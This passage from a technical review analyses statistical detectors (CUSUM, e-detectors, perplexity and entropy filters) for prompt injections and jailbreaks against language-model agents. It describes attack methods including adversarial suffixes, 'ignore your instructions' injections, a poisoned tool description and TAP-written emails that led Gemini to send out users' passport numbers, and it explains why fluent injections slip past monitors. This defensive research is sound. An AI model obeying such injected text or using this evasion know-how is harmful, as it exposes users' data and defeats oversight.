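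Setting $k$ to zero removes the downward drift, so the average run length is only about $(h+1.166)^2$. Even with a threshold of 100, a false alarm would occur after about 10,000 tokens on average. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use $k = 0$ in their main experiments, where each series covers one user message, but it would be a poor choice for a long agent transcript.

Quality engineers sometimes start the total at $h/2$ instead of zero after they restart a machine, so that the rule reacts faster if the fault remains. An agent's operator could do this each time the agent opens a web page. For a two-sided rule with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that the head start shortens the delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4. The head start also shortens the average time to a false alarm from 465 observations to 430, which corresponds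 to roughly a 7.5% chance of a false alarm soon after each start. At that rate, an agent that opened 100 harmless pages would trigger seven or eight extra alarms.

### When entropy falls

An upward rule cannot detect a fall in entropy, such as the one expected when an agent recites an attacker's string. If 50 tokens in a row score −2, $W_t$ stays at zero. A fall also makes an alarm less likely. In an example by Bourazas, an upward rule gives a false alarm every 200 observations on average, and a downward shift of a quarter of a standard deviation raises that average to about 970.

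A two-sided rule adds a second total for low scores,

$$V_t = \max(0,\; V_{t-1} - Z_t - k),$$

and raises an alarm when either total reaches $h$. With a symmetric bell curve, this doubles the rate of false alarms at the same threshold. To keep the average at one per 200 observations with $k = 0.5$, the operator has to raise $h$ from 3.50 to 4.17. For a shift of one standard deviation, that adds only one or two tokens of delay.

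The drawback is larger in a real transcript because copying a booking reference or a file path also lowers entropy. Entropy also cannot fall below zero. If the baseline for tool calls has a median of 0.1 nats and a scale of 0.3, an entropy of zero scores only −0.33. With $k = 0.5$, the downward total would then stay at zero, and the rule could never detect a drop in entropy during tool calls. Using the logarithm of entropy, with a small floor to avoid the logarithm of zero, would restore the difference between 0.1 and 0.001 nats.

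A wider spread can also set off the upward rule, even when the average stays the same. In Bourazas's example, doubling the standard deviation cuts the average time to an alarm from 200 observations to about 15. An agent that moves from plain prose to a page of names and prices may widen the spread without any attack, which is another reason to keep a separate baseline for each kind of text.

### How false alarms build up over a long run

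Suppose that a rule gives a false alarm at 1 token in 100,000. If tokens were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless transcript of 50,000 tokens would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{50{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 39\%.$$

For a transcript of 1,000 tokens, the chance would be 1%. To get the same 1% for the longer transcript, the operator would need a per-token false positive rate of about 1 in 5 million. A false positive rate measured on short chat prompts is therefore a poor guide to the rate on long agent runs.

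Tokens are not independent, which affects this calculation in two ways. High scores tend to come in clumps, for example where a page lists foreign surnames. If false alarms always came in groups of ten, the same rate per token would affect only about 5% of the long transcripts. But clumps also help a running sum reach its threshold, which raises the rate. Bourazas shows that a rule designed for one false alarm per 200 observations can give one every 38 when each value keeps half of the previous value's deviation from the mean. When successive values tend to alternate around the mean, it gives only one every 743. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) found the same pattern for a variant of CUSUM, with earlier false alarms as positive correlation increased.

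The usual remedy in industry is to predict each value from the previous ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors, which are closer to independent. This weakens the signal from a lasting shift, because the predictions adapt to it. Only the first error shows the full shift, and in the series just described, each later error shows half of it. Surprisal has a similar weakness, since a fluent injected sentence is surprising mainly in its opening words.

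Another option is to run CUSUM on averages of 50-token stretches instead of single tokens. Averaging removes much of the dependence between neighbouring values, but stretches of the same page remain somewhat dependent, and an alarm can come only at the end of a stretch.

### Setting the threshold on whole harmless transcripts

The operator can allow for any dependence between scores within a run, without modelling it, by treating each transcript as one observation. The operator runs the chosen rule over every harmless transcript in a calibration set, records the highest $W_t$ each one reaches, and sets $h$ near the top of these maxima. A new harmless run then causes a false alarm only if its own maximum passes $h$.

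Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, attach a guarantee to this procedure. The operator picks a false positive rate $\alpha$ and a small risk $\delta$ that the calibration set will be misleading (a different use of the letter from the shift above). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting threshold has a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$ per run. The smallest calibration set that can support this has

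$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

harmless runs, because even the highest of fewer maxima might be too low. With $\delta = 5\%$, the requirement is 29 runs for a false positive rate of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. At the minimum, the threshold is the highest maximum in the set, so one odd run can make the detector nearly useless. More runs allow a lower threshold. With 1,000 runs and a target of 1%, it is the fifth-highest maximum. Simply taking the level that 1% of the calibration runs exceed would put it at the eleventh-highest, with no margin for bad luck in the sample.

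The guarantee assumes that calibration runs and future harmless runs are independent draws from the same population. A new model or harness breaks this assumption, as does a calibration set of 300 runs that all perform the same task. An undetected attack in the calibration set can also raise the threshold and hide later attacks.

A longer run has more chances to reach a high total, so a single threshold may meet the 1% target overall while most of the false alarms fall on the longest runs. The operator can set separate thresholds for short and long runs, or let $h$ rise with length. If scores were independent and $k = 0.5$, $h$ would need to rise by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, according to Siegmund's formula. With live monitoring, the final length is unknown, so the threshold has to depend on the number of tokens so far, and calibration has to use the same moving threshold.

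When harmless transcripts are scarce, a block bootstrap can generate longer series from them for setting the alarm threshold. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses this method to set a CUSUM threshold for data whose distribution and dependence are unknown. For an agent, the operator would cut harmless series into blocks of consecutive tokens, join randomly chosen blocks into long artificial series, and adjust $h$ until false alarms occur at the desired rate. Blocks preserve the dependence between neighbouring tokens but lose any pattern longer than a block. Resampling also can't add kinds of harmless text that the original transcripts lack. Even a 50,000-token transcript contains very little information about how runs differ, because it comes from a single run.

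### Ten hijacked runs in ten thousand

The earlier example had 10 hijacked runs among 10,000 and a detector that caught 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. The table adds a higher and a lower false positive rate for comparison.

| False positive rate per run | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

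At 10%, a reviewer has to read about 112 flagged runs for each hijacked one. At 0.1%, about half of the alarms are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of runs is hijacked, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table holds the detection rate at 90% for comparison, but a real detector catches fewer attacks as its threshold rises. An evaluation that reports detection at a 10% false positive rate therefore leaves open how the detector would perform at 0.1%. Checking the lower rate takes thousands of harmless runs, and many published tests use only a few hundred to a thousand harmless prompts.

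The per-token false-alarm rate is a poor design target because even a low rate can flag many harmless runs. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, and assuming independent tokens, about 3,900 of 10,000 harmless runs of 50,000 tokens each would trigger an alarm.

### Which guarantees fail, and what can replace them

CUSUM's reputation rests partly on a theorem that it has the shortest worst-case delay among all rules with the same average time before a false alarm. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) explains that this result applies to independent observations with known distributions before and after the change. The running sum must also consist of log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable each observation is after the change than before it. For normally distributed scores whose mean shifts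 by $\delta$, the log-likelihood ratio is $\delta(Z_t - \delta/2)$, which is why $k$ is set to $\delta/2$.

Token entropies depend on one another, and nobody knows their distribution under a future attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues state that their entropy detector therefore inherits no optimality guarantee for its delay or false alarm rate. A weaker result covers many kinds of dependent data. The ratio of CUSUM's delay to the shortest possible delay approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer. But this result also requires the true likelihood ratios, conditional on all earlier data. Siegmund's formula and the published tables that link $h$ to the average run length also assume independence.

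Even a correct average run length does not limit the share of harmless runs that trigger an alarm. For example, a rule might raise an alarm at the first token in half of all harmless runs and never in the other half. Its average time to a false alarm is infinite, but its false positive rate is 50%.

Some newer tests replace independence with a condition that resembles a fair bet. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each token by a factor $L_t \ge 0$. On harmless text, the expected value of this factor must be at most 1, whatever came before. Ville's inequality then states that the chance of the stake ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however long the run. To detect a change that may begin anywhere, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new bet at every observation and add up the stakes:

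$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

An alarm at $M_t \ge 1/\alpha$ guarantees an average of at least $1/\alpha$ observations before a false alarm, without independence or a fixed distribution.

One bet that fits this framework is $L_t = 1 + \lambda(H_t - \mu)$, where $H_t$ is the entropy, $\mu$ is an upper limit on its expected value in harmless text, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and $1/\mu$. With $\mu = 1$ nat and $\lambda = 0.5$, an entropy of 3 nats doubles the stake and an entropy of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.6. A stretch at 3 nats would take the total past 100,000 in 16 tokens. The limit has to hold at every position given the earlier entropies, not just on average over a transcript. Entropy often jumps at the start of an action, so a limit high enough for those tokens would be too high for the rest. The operator can use a different limit for each kind of position, but has to fix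 it before seeing the entropy there and still has to know that it holds for harmless text.

Shin and colleagues can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is closer to what an operator wants. They give the bets starting stakes that add up to no more than 1. Bets on later changes start with smaller stakes, so the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

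A bet on tokens the agent writes can have an exact guarantee, because the model samples each token from known probabilities $p$. For any alternative distribution $q$, the factor $q(x_t)/p(x_t)$ therefore has an expected value of 1 (or slightly less, if $q$ includes tokens that $p$ rules out). This test has no power to detect a hijacked agent, however. The injected text changes the agent's probabilities, but the agent still samples from them, so the bet stays fair. The test could reveal that some other source wrote part of the transcript. For a web page, the guarantee no longer holds because $p$ only predicts someone else's text.

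Sadhuka and colleagues use labelled runs to learn how much more probable a sequence of scores is in failed runs than in successful ones, and use whole successful runs to calibrate the alarm threshold. Their scores came from models that judged each step, not from surprisal. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, they allowed a false alarm rate of 40%, which is far too high for most monitoring. With calibrated thresholds, the learned ratio caught 78% of failed runs with a false alarm rate of 31%, while the raw scores caught only 36% with a false alarm rate of 12%. When they instead took the threshold for the learned ratio from Ville's inequality, the false alarm rate was 41%, just over the limit, because the ratio was only an estimate. A few hundred labelled runs were enough for calibration in these experiments. To detect hijacking this way, an operator would need examples of both hijacked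 and harmless runs, and staged attacks may not resemble real ones.

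## Flagging attack text as the agent reads it

Flagging attack text as an agent reads it can stop the attack before the model acts. The earliest filters to do this, from 2023, targeted jailbreaks that end in an adversarial suffix. They used the simplest rule, a threshold on the perplexity of the whole prompt.

### The first perplexity filters

The suffixes came from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search published the same year. GCG starts with a fixed number of tokens and repeatedly replaces them, using the model's gradients to find replacements that make a harmful answer more likely. The search doesn't select for readable text, so the result is typically a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

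Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, or a mean surprisal above 6.9 nats, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026). A perplexity threshold alone also flagged harmless prompts, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and prompt length. Jain and colleagues studied perplexity filters in the same year as Alon and Kamfonas. The windowed version of these filters goes back to this early work.

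Hu and colleagues also tried to locate the suffix, using a detector that labels each token as normal or adversarial. The detector compares two explanations for each token. One is that the token comes from ordinary language, with the probability GPT-2 gives it. The other is that it comes from an attack, in which every token made of ASCII characters is equally likely. If there are 50,000 such tokens, a token counts as evidence of an attack only when its surprisal exceeds log 50,000, or 10.8 nats. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, was enough for this and runs on an ordinary processor.

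The detector perfectly separated 107 test requests with a GCG suffix from 107 without one. It was less accurate at locating the suffix: it found 79% of the suffix tokens, but 37% of the tokens it marked lay outside the suffix. This gives an F1 of 0.70, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are real) and recall (the true positive rate).

The test was easy because all the attacks came from GCG. One of the paper's tables also reports token-level results that are identical to four decimal places across eight models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. This is implausible because different models assign different probabilities, so the table is weak support for the paper's conclusion that a larger model brings no benefit.

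### Suffixes that read like English

Newer attacks avoid the high surprisal that these filters relied on. AutoDAN writes a suffix from left to right, choosing each token both to make the harmful answer more likely and to keep the text readable. AdvPrompter trains a smaller language model to write the suffix. BEAST explores several candidate continuations in parallel, and AutoDAN-HGA recombines the best candidates with a genetic algorithm. A readable suffix might average 4 nats per token, far below the 10.8 that the token-by-token detector needs.

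Alshaalan and Rodrigues built their detector, CPD Online, for these attacks. It runs CUSUM on the entropy of the user's message, with the system prompt as the baseline. Their benchmark contains 1,012 attack prompts, each a harmful request followed by a suffix. Of these, 312 come from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST, and 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA. The benchmark also contains 1,012 harmless prompts, half from TyDiQA, a multilingual question set, and half from OpenOrca, a set of varied instructions. The harmless prompts match the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST prompts in perplexity.

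For each of six open models, the researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. The table compares CPD Online with whole-prompt perplexity and with the surprisal window that worked best for each model.

| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity (AUROC) | Best surprisal window (F1 / AUROC) | CUSUM on entropy (F1 / AUROC) |
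|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.77 (15 tokens) | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.78 (10 tokens) | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.85 (1 token) | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.84 (10 tokens) | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.91 (1 token) | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.85 (10 tokens) | 0.85 / 0.91 |

Whole-prompt perplexity ranks attacks no better than chance, as the matching was meant to ensure. Its best F1 is 0.67 on every model. A detector that flags everything gets the same score on this benchmark, because half of its alarms are correct and it misses no attacks.

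CUSUM clearly beats the best window on both LLaMA models and on Qwen2.5-14B. On the other three models, its lead in F1 is 0.03 or less, while the standard deviation of its F1 across the five test parts is 0.08 to 0.11. On Vicuna-7B, a threshold on the single most surprising token has a higher AUROC than CUSUM.

In the average traces, the running sum climbs quickly after a GCG suffix begins. With AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, it climbs more slowly and varies more from prompt to prompt. Fluent suffixes therefore seem to raise entropy a little at many positions, a kind of change that CUSUM is well suited to detect.

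### Adding up the scores matters more than which score

CPD Online differs from a windowed perplexity filter in that it uses a running sum, and entropy instead of surprisal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used LLaMA-2-7B to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Rule | Surprisal (F1 / AUROC) | Entropy (F1 / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.874 / 0.918 | 0.818 / 0.878 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 / 0.783 | 0.699 / 0.706 |

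Moving from a single-token threshold to CUSUM raises F1 by 0.14 for surprisal and 0.12 for entropy. A wider window does not close the gap, since the best one for surprisal reaches only 0.737. With CUSUM, surprisal scores almost 0.06 higher than entropy, but the paper does not use surprisal with CUSUM outside this experiment. The researchers kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a baseline, but the model also assigns a surprisal to each system prompt token, so the same approach looks possible for surprisal. The comparison covers one model, and an operator who records both series can repeat it with little extra compute.

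The main results use a slack of $k = 0$, which suits only short texts. With $k = 0.5$, F1 falls from 0.82 to 0.77 on LLaMA-2-7B. On the two Vicuna models it falls to 0.71 and 0.70, below the 0.77 of their best windows. A slack of −0.5 gives the highest F1 on all six models, between 0.81 and 0.86, but it adds half a standard deviation to the sum at every token. Over thousands of harmless tokens, the sum would pass any practical threshold. An agent's operator therefore could not use the settings that score best on the benchmark for a whole transcript, although restarting the sum for each message or tool result would help.

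Part of CPD Online's advantage may also come from length, if prompts with a suffix are longer on average. The harmless prompts match the attacks in perplexity but not in length, and with $k = 0$ the sum can climb higher in a longer text. The average traces turn upward where the suffix starts, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation.

### Where the alarms fall and how many are false

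An alarm is more useful if it occurs inside the attack text, because a reviewer then knows where to look. At the threshold with the best F1 on LLaMA-2-7B, 79.55% of the prompts that CPD Online flagged were attacks with the alarm inside the suffix, and 20.45% were harmless prompts. No alarm came before a suffix. For detectors that used windows of 1 to 20 tokens, only 17% to 46% of flagged prompts were attacks with the alarm wholly inside the suffix, and 34% to 45% were harmless. In most of the remaining cases, the window straddled the start of the suffix, or alarms occurred both before and after that point.

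These figures make a running sum look somewhat better than it is, because the suffix always comes at the end of the text, and any rule that needs time to build up tends to raise its alarm late. An injected instruction in the middle of a web page would be a harder test.

The shares also reveal the false positive rate. Precision $P$ is 0.7955, and F1 is 0.818. Solving the definition of F1 for recall gives

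$$R = \frac{P \times F_1}{2P - F_1} = \frac{0.7955 \times 0.818}{1.591 - 0.818} \approx 0.84.$$

Because the benchmark has equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, the false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = R \times \frac{1-P}{P} \approx 0.84 \times \frac{0.2045}{0.7955} \approx 0.22.$$

CPD Online therefore caught about 850 of the 1,012 attacks and flagged about 220 of the 1,012 harmless prompts. If 10 of 10,000 messages contained an attack, the same rates would give about eight true alarms and 2,200 false ones. With that many false alarms, reviewers could not use CPD Online on its own, but it might still help decide which messages to check with a detector that needs more compute.

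A separate test by the same researchers found similar rates overall and more encouraging results on harmless text that is hard to predict. It used 724 attacks from three families and made the harmless prompts progressively harder to predict, with a new threshold for each condition. CPD Online flagged 29% of the harmless prompts when their perplexity matched that of the fluent attacks, 20% at twice that perplexity, and 18% at three times. It caught 83% to 84% of attacks in all three conditions. Over the same conditions, the false positive rate of a 15-token surprisal window rose from 37% to 49% and then to 99%. The difference matters because harmless text in a technical style or an unfamiliar language can have high surprisal throughout.

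### Attacks that the threshold has not seen

An operator has to set the threshold before knowing what the next attack will look like. To simulate this, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one attack family at a time, chose the threshold using the others, and tested it on the omitted family and harmless prompts. With all five families in the pool and $k = 0$, the mean F1 was 0.47 for CPD Online and 0.48 for the best window. The window also scored higher with pools of three and four families, by about 0.02. With $k = -0.5$, CPD Online scored higher by 0.02 to 0.03.

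Most of the fall from about 0.8 comes from the mix of prompts. A single family has only 100 to 312 attacks, but the harmless prompts still number 1,012. Suppose that the detector keeps its rates from the main test on LLaMA-2-7B and catches 84% of a new family of 200 attacks. It then has 168 true alarms, 219 false alarms and 32 misses, for an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 168}{2 \times 168 + 219 + 32} \approx 0.57.$$

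Averaging the same calculation over the five families gives 0.56, so the observed 0.47 suggests only a moderate loss on new attacks. The ranking of prompts also remained accurate, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 at $k = -0.5$. But CPD Online no longer clearly outperforms the windows. The comparison slightly favors the windows, since it uses the best length for each family, chosen after the results were known.

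Results also depend heavily on where a test's attacks come from. CPD Online reached an F1 of 0.98 on prompts released with SPD, a detector trained on labelled examples, compared with 0.90 for SPD.

### Jailbreaks without a suffix

All of these attacks append machine-generated text to a request. A person can instead write a jailbreak as a role-play, a hypothetical scenario or a request from an invented expert. Such a prompt has no suffix, and its harm lies in its meaning.

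Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreaks, mostly of this kind, from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. They tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, protected by one defence at a time. They tested the perplexity filter with a sliding window of 10 tokens at five thresholds, which produced 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

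The 3,000 records are weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be, because each prompt appears in 30 of them. The experiment shows that five particular thresholds failed, but it did not measure false alarms on harmless prompts, so it does not show how a lower threshold would trade missed attacks against false alarms. The paper adds that a token-ratio heuristic filtered out another 803 records even though none exceeded the perplexity threshold, so perplexity contributed nothing to the defence. Alon and Kamfonas had already acknowledged that their method fails on prompts written by people.

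Defences built on other principles did little better than the perplexity filter. On average, the six models complied with 13.3% of the prompts with no defence and 11.5% with the filter. SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt with random character changes and takes a majority vote, raised the rate to 15.2%. The best of the five defences against single prompts, which masks some words and has the model fill them in again, lowered it to 10.7%. The models differed widely, and four of the six refused every prompt even with no defence.

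The audit also shows that CUSUM does not work when the underlying score is uninformative. In a further experiment, the attacker spread a harmful request over four messages. Pratap and colleagues scored each message for harmfulness, using either keywords or a language model, and ran CUSUM on those scores. The rule caught 12% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks and flagged 15% of the conversations in which no jailbreak succeeded. Each message looked polite, so the scores did not rise steadily. The experiment did not use surprisal or entropy, but the same limit applies to them. CPD Online's benchmark includes no human-written jailbreaks.

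### Injected instructions in a user's message

CPD Online's benchmark also leaves out prompt injections in web pages, emails and other tool results, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues name as future work. Tests of simpler perplexity filters give some idea of how well CPD Online might detect them.

An early benchmark, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), tested whole-text and windowed perplexity filters. For each task, it set the thresholds so that at most 1% of 100 clean examples would trigger an alarm. Both filters missed most attacks because, according to the paper, data with an injected instruction still reads well and therefore has low perplexity.

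*PVDetector* (2026) allows a direct comparison between hand-written and machine-searched injections. The target was RecipeMaster, a cooking assistant instructed to refuse requests on other topics. The researchers took off-topic requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. They added text meant to make the assistant comply. In the "ignore" attack, this text tells the model to disregard its instructions. In "fake completion", it falsely states that the original task is over, and "combined" uses several such tricks together. The table gives the share of attacks that the perplexity filter missed, as a range over three models. The filter flagged 0.3% to 2.9% of harmless queries.

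| Attack | Missed, Alpaca requests | Missed, MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 35–48% | 95–99% |
| Fake completion | 34–78% | 95–100% |
| Combined | 24–65% | 94–100% |
| GCG | 0–3% | 27–50% |
| Ignore plus GCG | 0–3% | 29–51% |

The filter still works well against GCG on short requests. It misses far more attacks when the request is an exam question, probably because these questions are longer, which brings the average surprisal of the whole message closer to that of the question alone.

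The results for hand-written attacks on Alpaca requests would probably be worse in a real deployment. A language model wrote the harmless queries, and such text tends to be easy to predict. The harmless queries were also all about cooking, so the threshold could be low enough that an off-topic request can exceed it even without an injection. Messages from real users vary more and would require a higher threshold.

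### Injected instructions in tool descriptions and tool results

An attacker can also plant instructions in a tool's description, the text that tells an agent what a tool does and how to call it. The agent may read these instructions even if it never uses the tool. Song, Dai and Tao (2026) collected 377 such descriptions and 126 harmless ones for *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*. In one example, the description of a tool that returns the current directory includes a polite request, signed "The user", for the agent to write that directory to a file before it does anything else.

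The perplexity filter missed all 377 attacks and flagged none of the 63 harmless descriptions in its test. The threshold was set using the other 63 harmless descriptions, with a target false positive rate of 1%. That is far too few for such a target, since a single odd description can push the threshold above the attacks' scores. The filter was useless at this threshold, but injected descriptions might still have scored somewhat higher than harmless ones on average. Song and colleagues attribute the failure to the fluent English of the attacks.

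Like perplexity, a language model with 8 billion parameters did poorly at separating attacks from harmless descriptions. When the researchers asked it whether each description contained an injection, it flagged every attack but also 91% of the harmless descriptions. Harmless descriptions also consist of instructions to the agent, so neither unusual wording nor the presence of a command distinguishes them from attacks. The researchers' own method, which compares the description with a summary of the tool's code, missed 3.5% of attacks and flagged 12.7% of harmless tools.

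Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) provides the evidence closest to a working agent. Gemini 2.0 could use tools, including one that sends email, and the injected text was designed to make it send the user's private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. Three automated methods searched for effective wording. TAP has a language model rewrite the attack repeatedly, Actor-Critic guides the rewriting with a score from a second component, and Beam Search adds tokens to a written instruction.

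With a perplexity filter in place, the attacks succeeded 99.8% of the time for TAP, 97.8% for Beam Search and 65.4% for Actor-Critic, even though the attackers had not adapted their searches to the filter. Against an undefended Gemini, TAP succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts to steal a passport number, depending on the kind of email or calendar data. TAP's text resembles an urgent notice from an IT department about server maintenance, which is common enough in real email. A defence that warned the model about injected instructions cut the three success rates to 1.2%, 0.2% and 5.8%, respectively.

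The Beam Search result is more surprising because the paper's example of such an attack ends in about 20 unrelated words and fragments, which a filter should flag. The fluent instruction before them may have kept the average low. A window or running sum would be much more likely to catch the jumbled ending, but neither would help with TAP's text, which has no such ending.

### Why an ordinary instruction does not stand out

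A request can have low surprisal even when the agent should not obey it, because surprisal measures how predictable a text is, not whether it has authority over the agent. Emails routinely contain requests to send a document, web pages contain instructions to log in, and software manuals contain commands to run. A model trained on such text assigns a higher probability to requests in these places.

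*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) isolates this problem with 8,400 paired emails. The two emails in each pair have the same professional body and differ in one clause, which asserts authority in one of them. Neither contains phrases such as "ignore all instructions". Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers that Meta trained to recognize injections, scored AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart.

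The experiment did not test a perplexity filter, but simple arithmetic suggests that one would also perform poorly. If the altered clause takes up 15 tokens of a 200-token email and averages 2 nats more surprisal per token than the neutral one, the email's mean rises by only 0.15 nats. The experiment also paired each scenario with two user requests, one that authorized only reading and one that authorized action. Whether the agent should follow instructions in an email depends on that permission, which a filter given only the email cannot take into account.

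An injected sentence in a page of search results is more likely to stand out, but mainly in its opening words. Suppose its first four tokens have a surprisal of 7 nats each and the next 21 average 1.8 nats. The whole sentence then averages 2.6 nats, so a window around it would score lower than the surrounding web text if that text averages 3 nats.

CUSUM does better but still misses the injection. With a baseline mean of 3 nats, a standard deviation of 2.5 and $k = 0.5$, each of the four opening tokens adds 1.1 to the sum, which peaks at 4.4. The sum then falls by about 1 per token and returns to zero five tokens later. The peak is below a threshold of 5, and much further below the threshold a long transcript needs.

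Entropy may respond even less than surprisal. The entropy at the first injected token depends only on the text before it, so the change of subject can't affect it. Entropy rises afterwards only if the new sentence is harder to predict than the page was. A suffix like those in CPD Online's benchmark disrupts the model's predictions over many tokens, whereas a clear instruction soon becomes easy to predict.

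Few published injection methods are designed to produce strange text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks. In 19, the attack text came from a human-written template or from a language model following simple rules. Another 14 used automated search, which may or may not produce readable text. The last four hid instructions in unusual formats, such as ASCII art or Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. These counts of research papers do not show how common each method is in real attacks.

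A Base64 string is hard to predict, so it should trigger a surprisal alarm even on a web page. However, the source code of harmless pages also contains encoded images, access keys and long random identifiers. A tool that returns raw page source therefore needs a higher alarm threshold than one that returns only the visible text, and the higher threshold is more likely to miss an encoded instruction.

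## Flagging a hijacked or jailbroken agent from what it writes

An attack that gets past an input filter may still change the probabilities of the tokens the agent writes. Two studies from 2026 measured this change with entropy and found opposite effects. Pang and colleagues found that entropy falls and stays low while a model writes a string that an attacker dictated. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* found higher entropy in hijacked agents than in agents that kept to the user's task.

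### A run of near-certain tokens

DualSentinel, the detector that Pang and colleagues built, targets attacks that make a model emit exact text, such as a link, a command or a false claim. The attack may be a prompt injection or a backdoor, a response that an attacker has trained into the model and that a trigger phrase sets off. At each step, DualSentinel takes the 20 most likely candidates, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and computes the entropy. It then applies these rules:

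1. The mean of the last five entropies must be at most 0.01 nats.
2. That mean must lie within one standard deviation of the previous step's mean, using the standard deviation of the previous five entropies.
3. If both conditions hold for six steps in a row, DualSentinel flags the reply. It also flags a reply that meets both conditions for fewer steps and then ends, which catches short strings.

The entropy threshold is very strict. If the top candidate has a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and the other 19 share the rest equally, the entropy is

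$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log\frac{\varepsilon}{19},$$

which reaches 0.01 when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0009. The top candidate then has a probability of 99.9%. Entropy cannot be negative, so a mean of 0.01 over five tokens also rules out any single token above 0.05. Six overlapping windows of five tokens cover ten tokens. The main trigger therefore needs ten tokens in a row, each with a top candidate above 99%.

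Harmless replies also contain such stretches, for example in common phrases and idioms. When DualSentinel flags a reply, it therefore stops the model and starts a second run, adding an instruction at the front of the prompt to rephrase the original request creatively instead of carrying it out. A harmless reply should now be different and less predictable. But the trigger or injected instruction is still in the prompt, so an attacked model should produce the dictated string again. DualSentinel raises an alarm only if entropy also falls and stays low in the second run. Otherwise, the model goes back to the original request.

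This adds little time because few harmless replies need a second run, and both runs stop as soon as the pattern appears. In tests on Qwen2.5 models, harmless replies took 0.8% longer on average. Harmless replies of the kind that a simpler detector often mistook for attacks took 2% to 15% longer. In an agent, the harness would have to block tool calls during the second run, because a model that repeats a malicious payment order could otherwise pay twice.

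### How many harmless replies DualSentinel flags

The preprint's abstract claims "near-zero false positives". The table compares its detector with two others on a long dictated string. One flags an input if GPT-2 gives it a perplexity above 25. The other, *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), flags a reply once more than ten tokens in a row have a top candidate with a probability above 99%. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate, averaged over four injection methods and four kinds of backdoor trigger.

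| Test prompts and models | Input perplexity | ConfGuard | DualSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, LLaMA-2 | 99.5% / 99.6% | 98.4% / 32.9% | 96.7% / 13.2% |
| Alpaca, Qwen2.5 | 71.1% / 32.2% | 98.0% / 17.5% | 96.5% / 5.0% |
| XSum, LLaMA-2 | 96.6% / 92.9% | 99.8% / 22.2% | 96.5% / 5.5% |
| XSum, Qwen2.5 | 98.3% / 93.9% | 99.7% / 16.4% | 99.5% / 4.0% |

DualSentinel has by far the best balance of the three, but its false positive rate of 4% to 13% is not near zero. If 10 of 10,000 replies contained an attack, DualSentinel would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 500 harmless replies at a 5% rate, or 1,300 at 13%. Over a harmless agent run of 20 replies, a 5% rate would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independence. In the abstract of the version published at USENIX Security in August 2026, Pang and colleagues claim only "the lowest false positives".

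Results on commercial models were somewhat better. With GPT-4o, DualSentinel caught at least 96% of attacks in every test, with a false positive rate of 4.8% on Alpaca and 0% on XSum. OpenAI's strongest current models do not return the log-probabilities DualSentinel needs, so customers could not run it on them.

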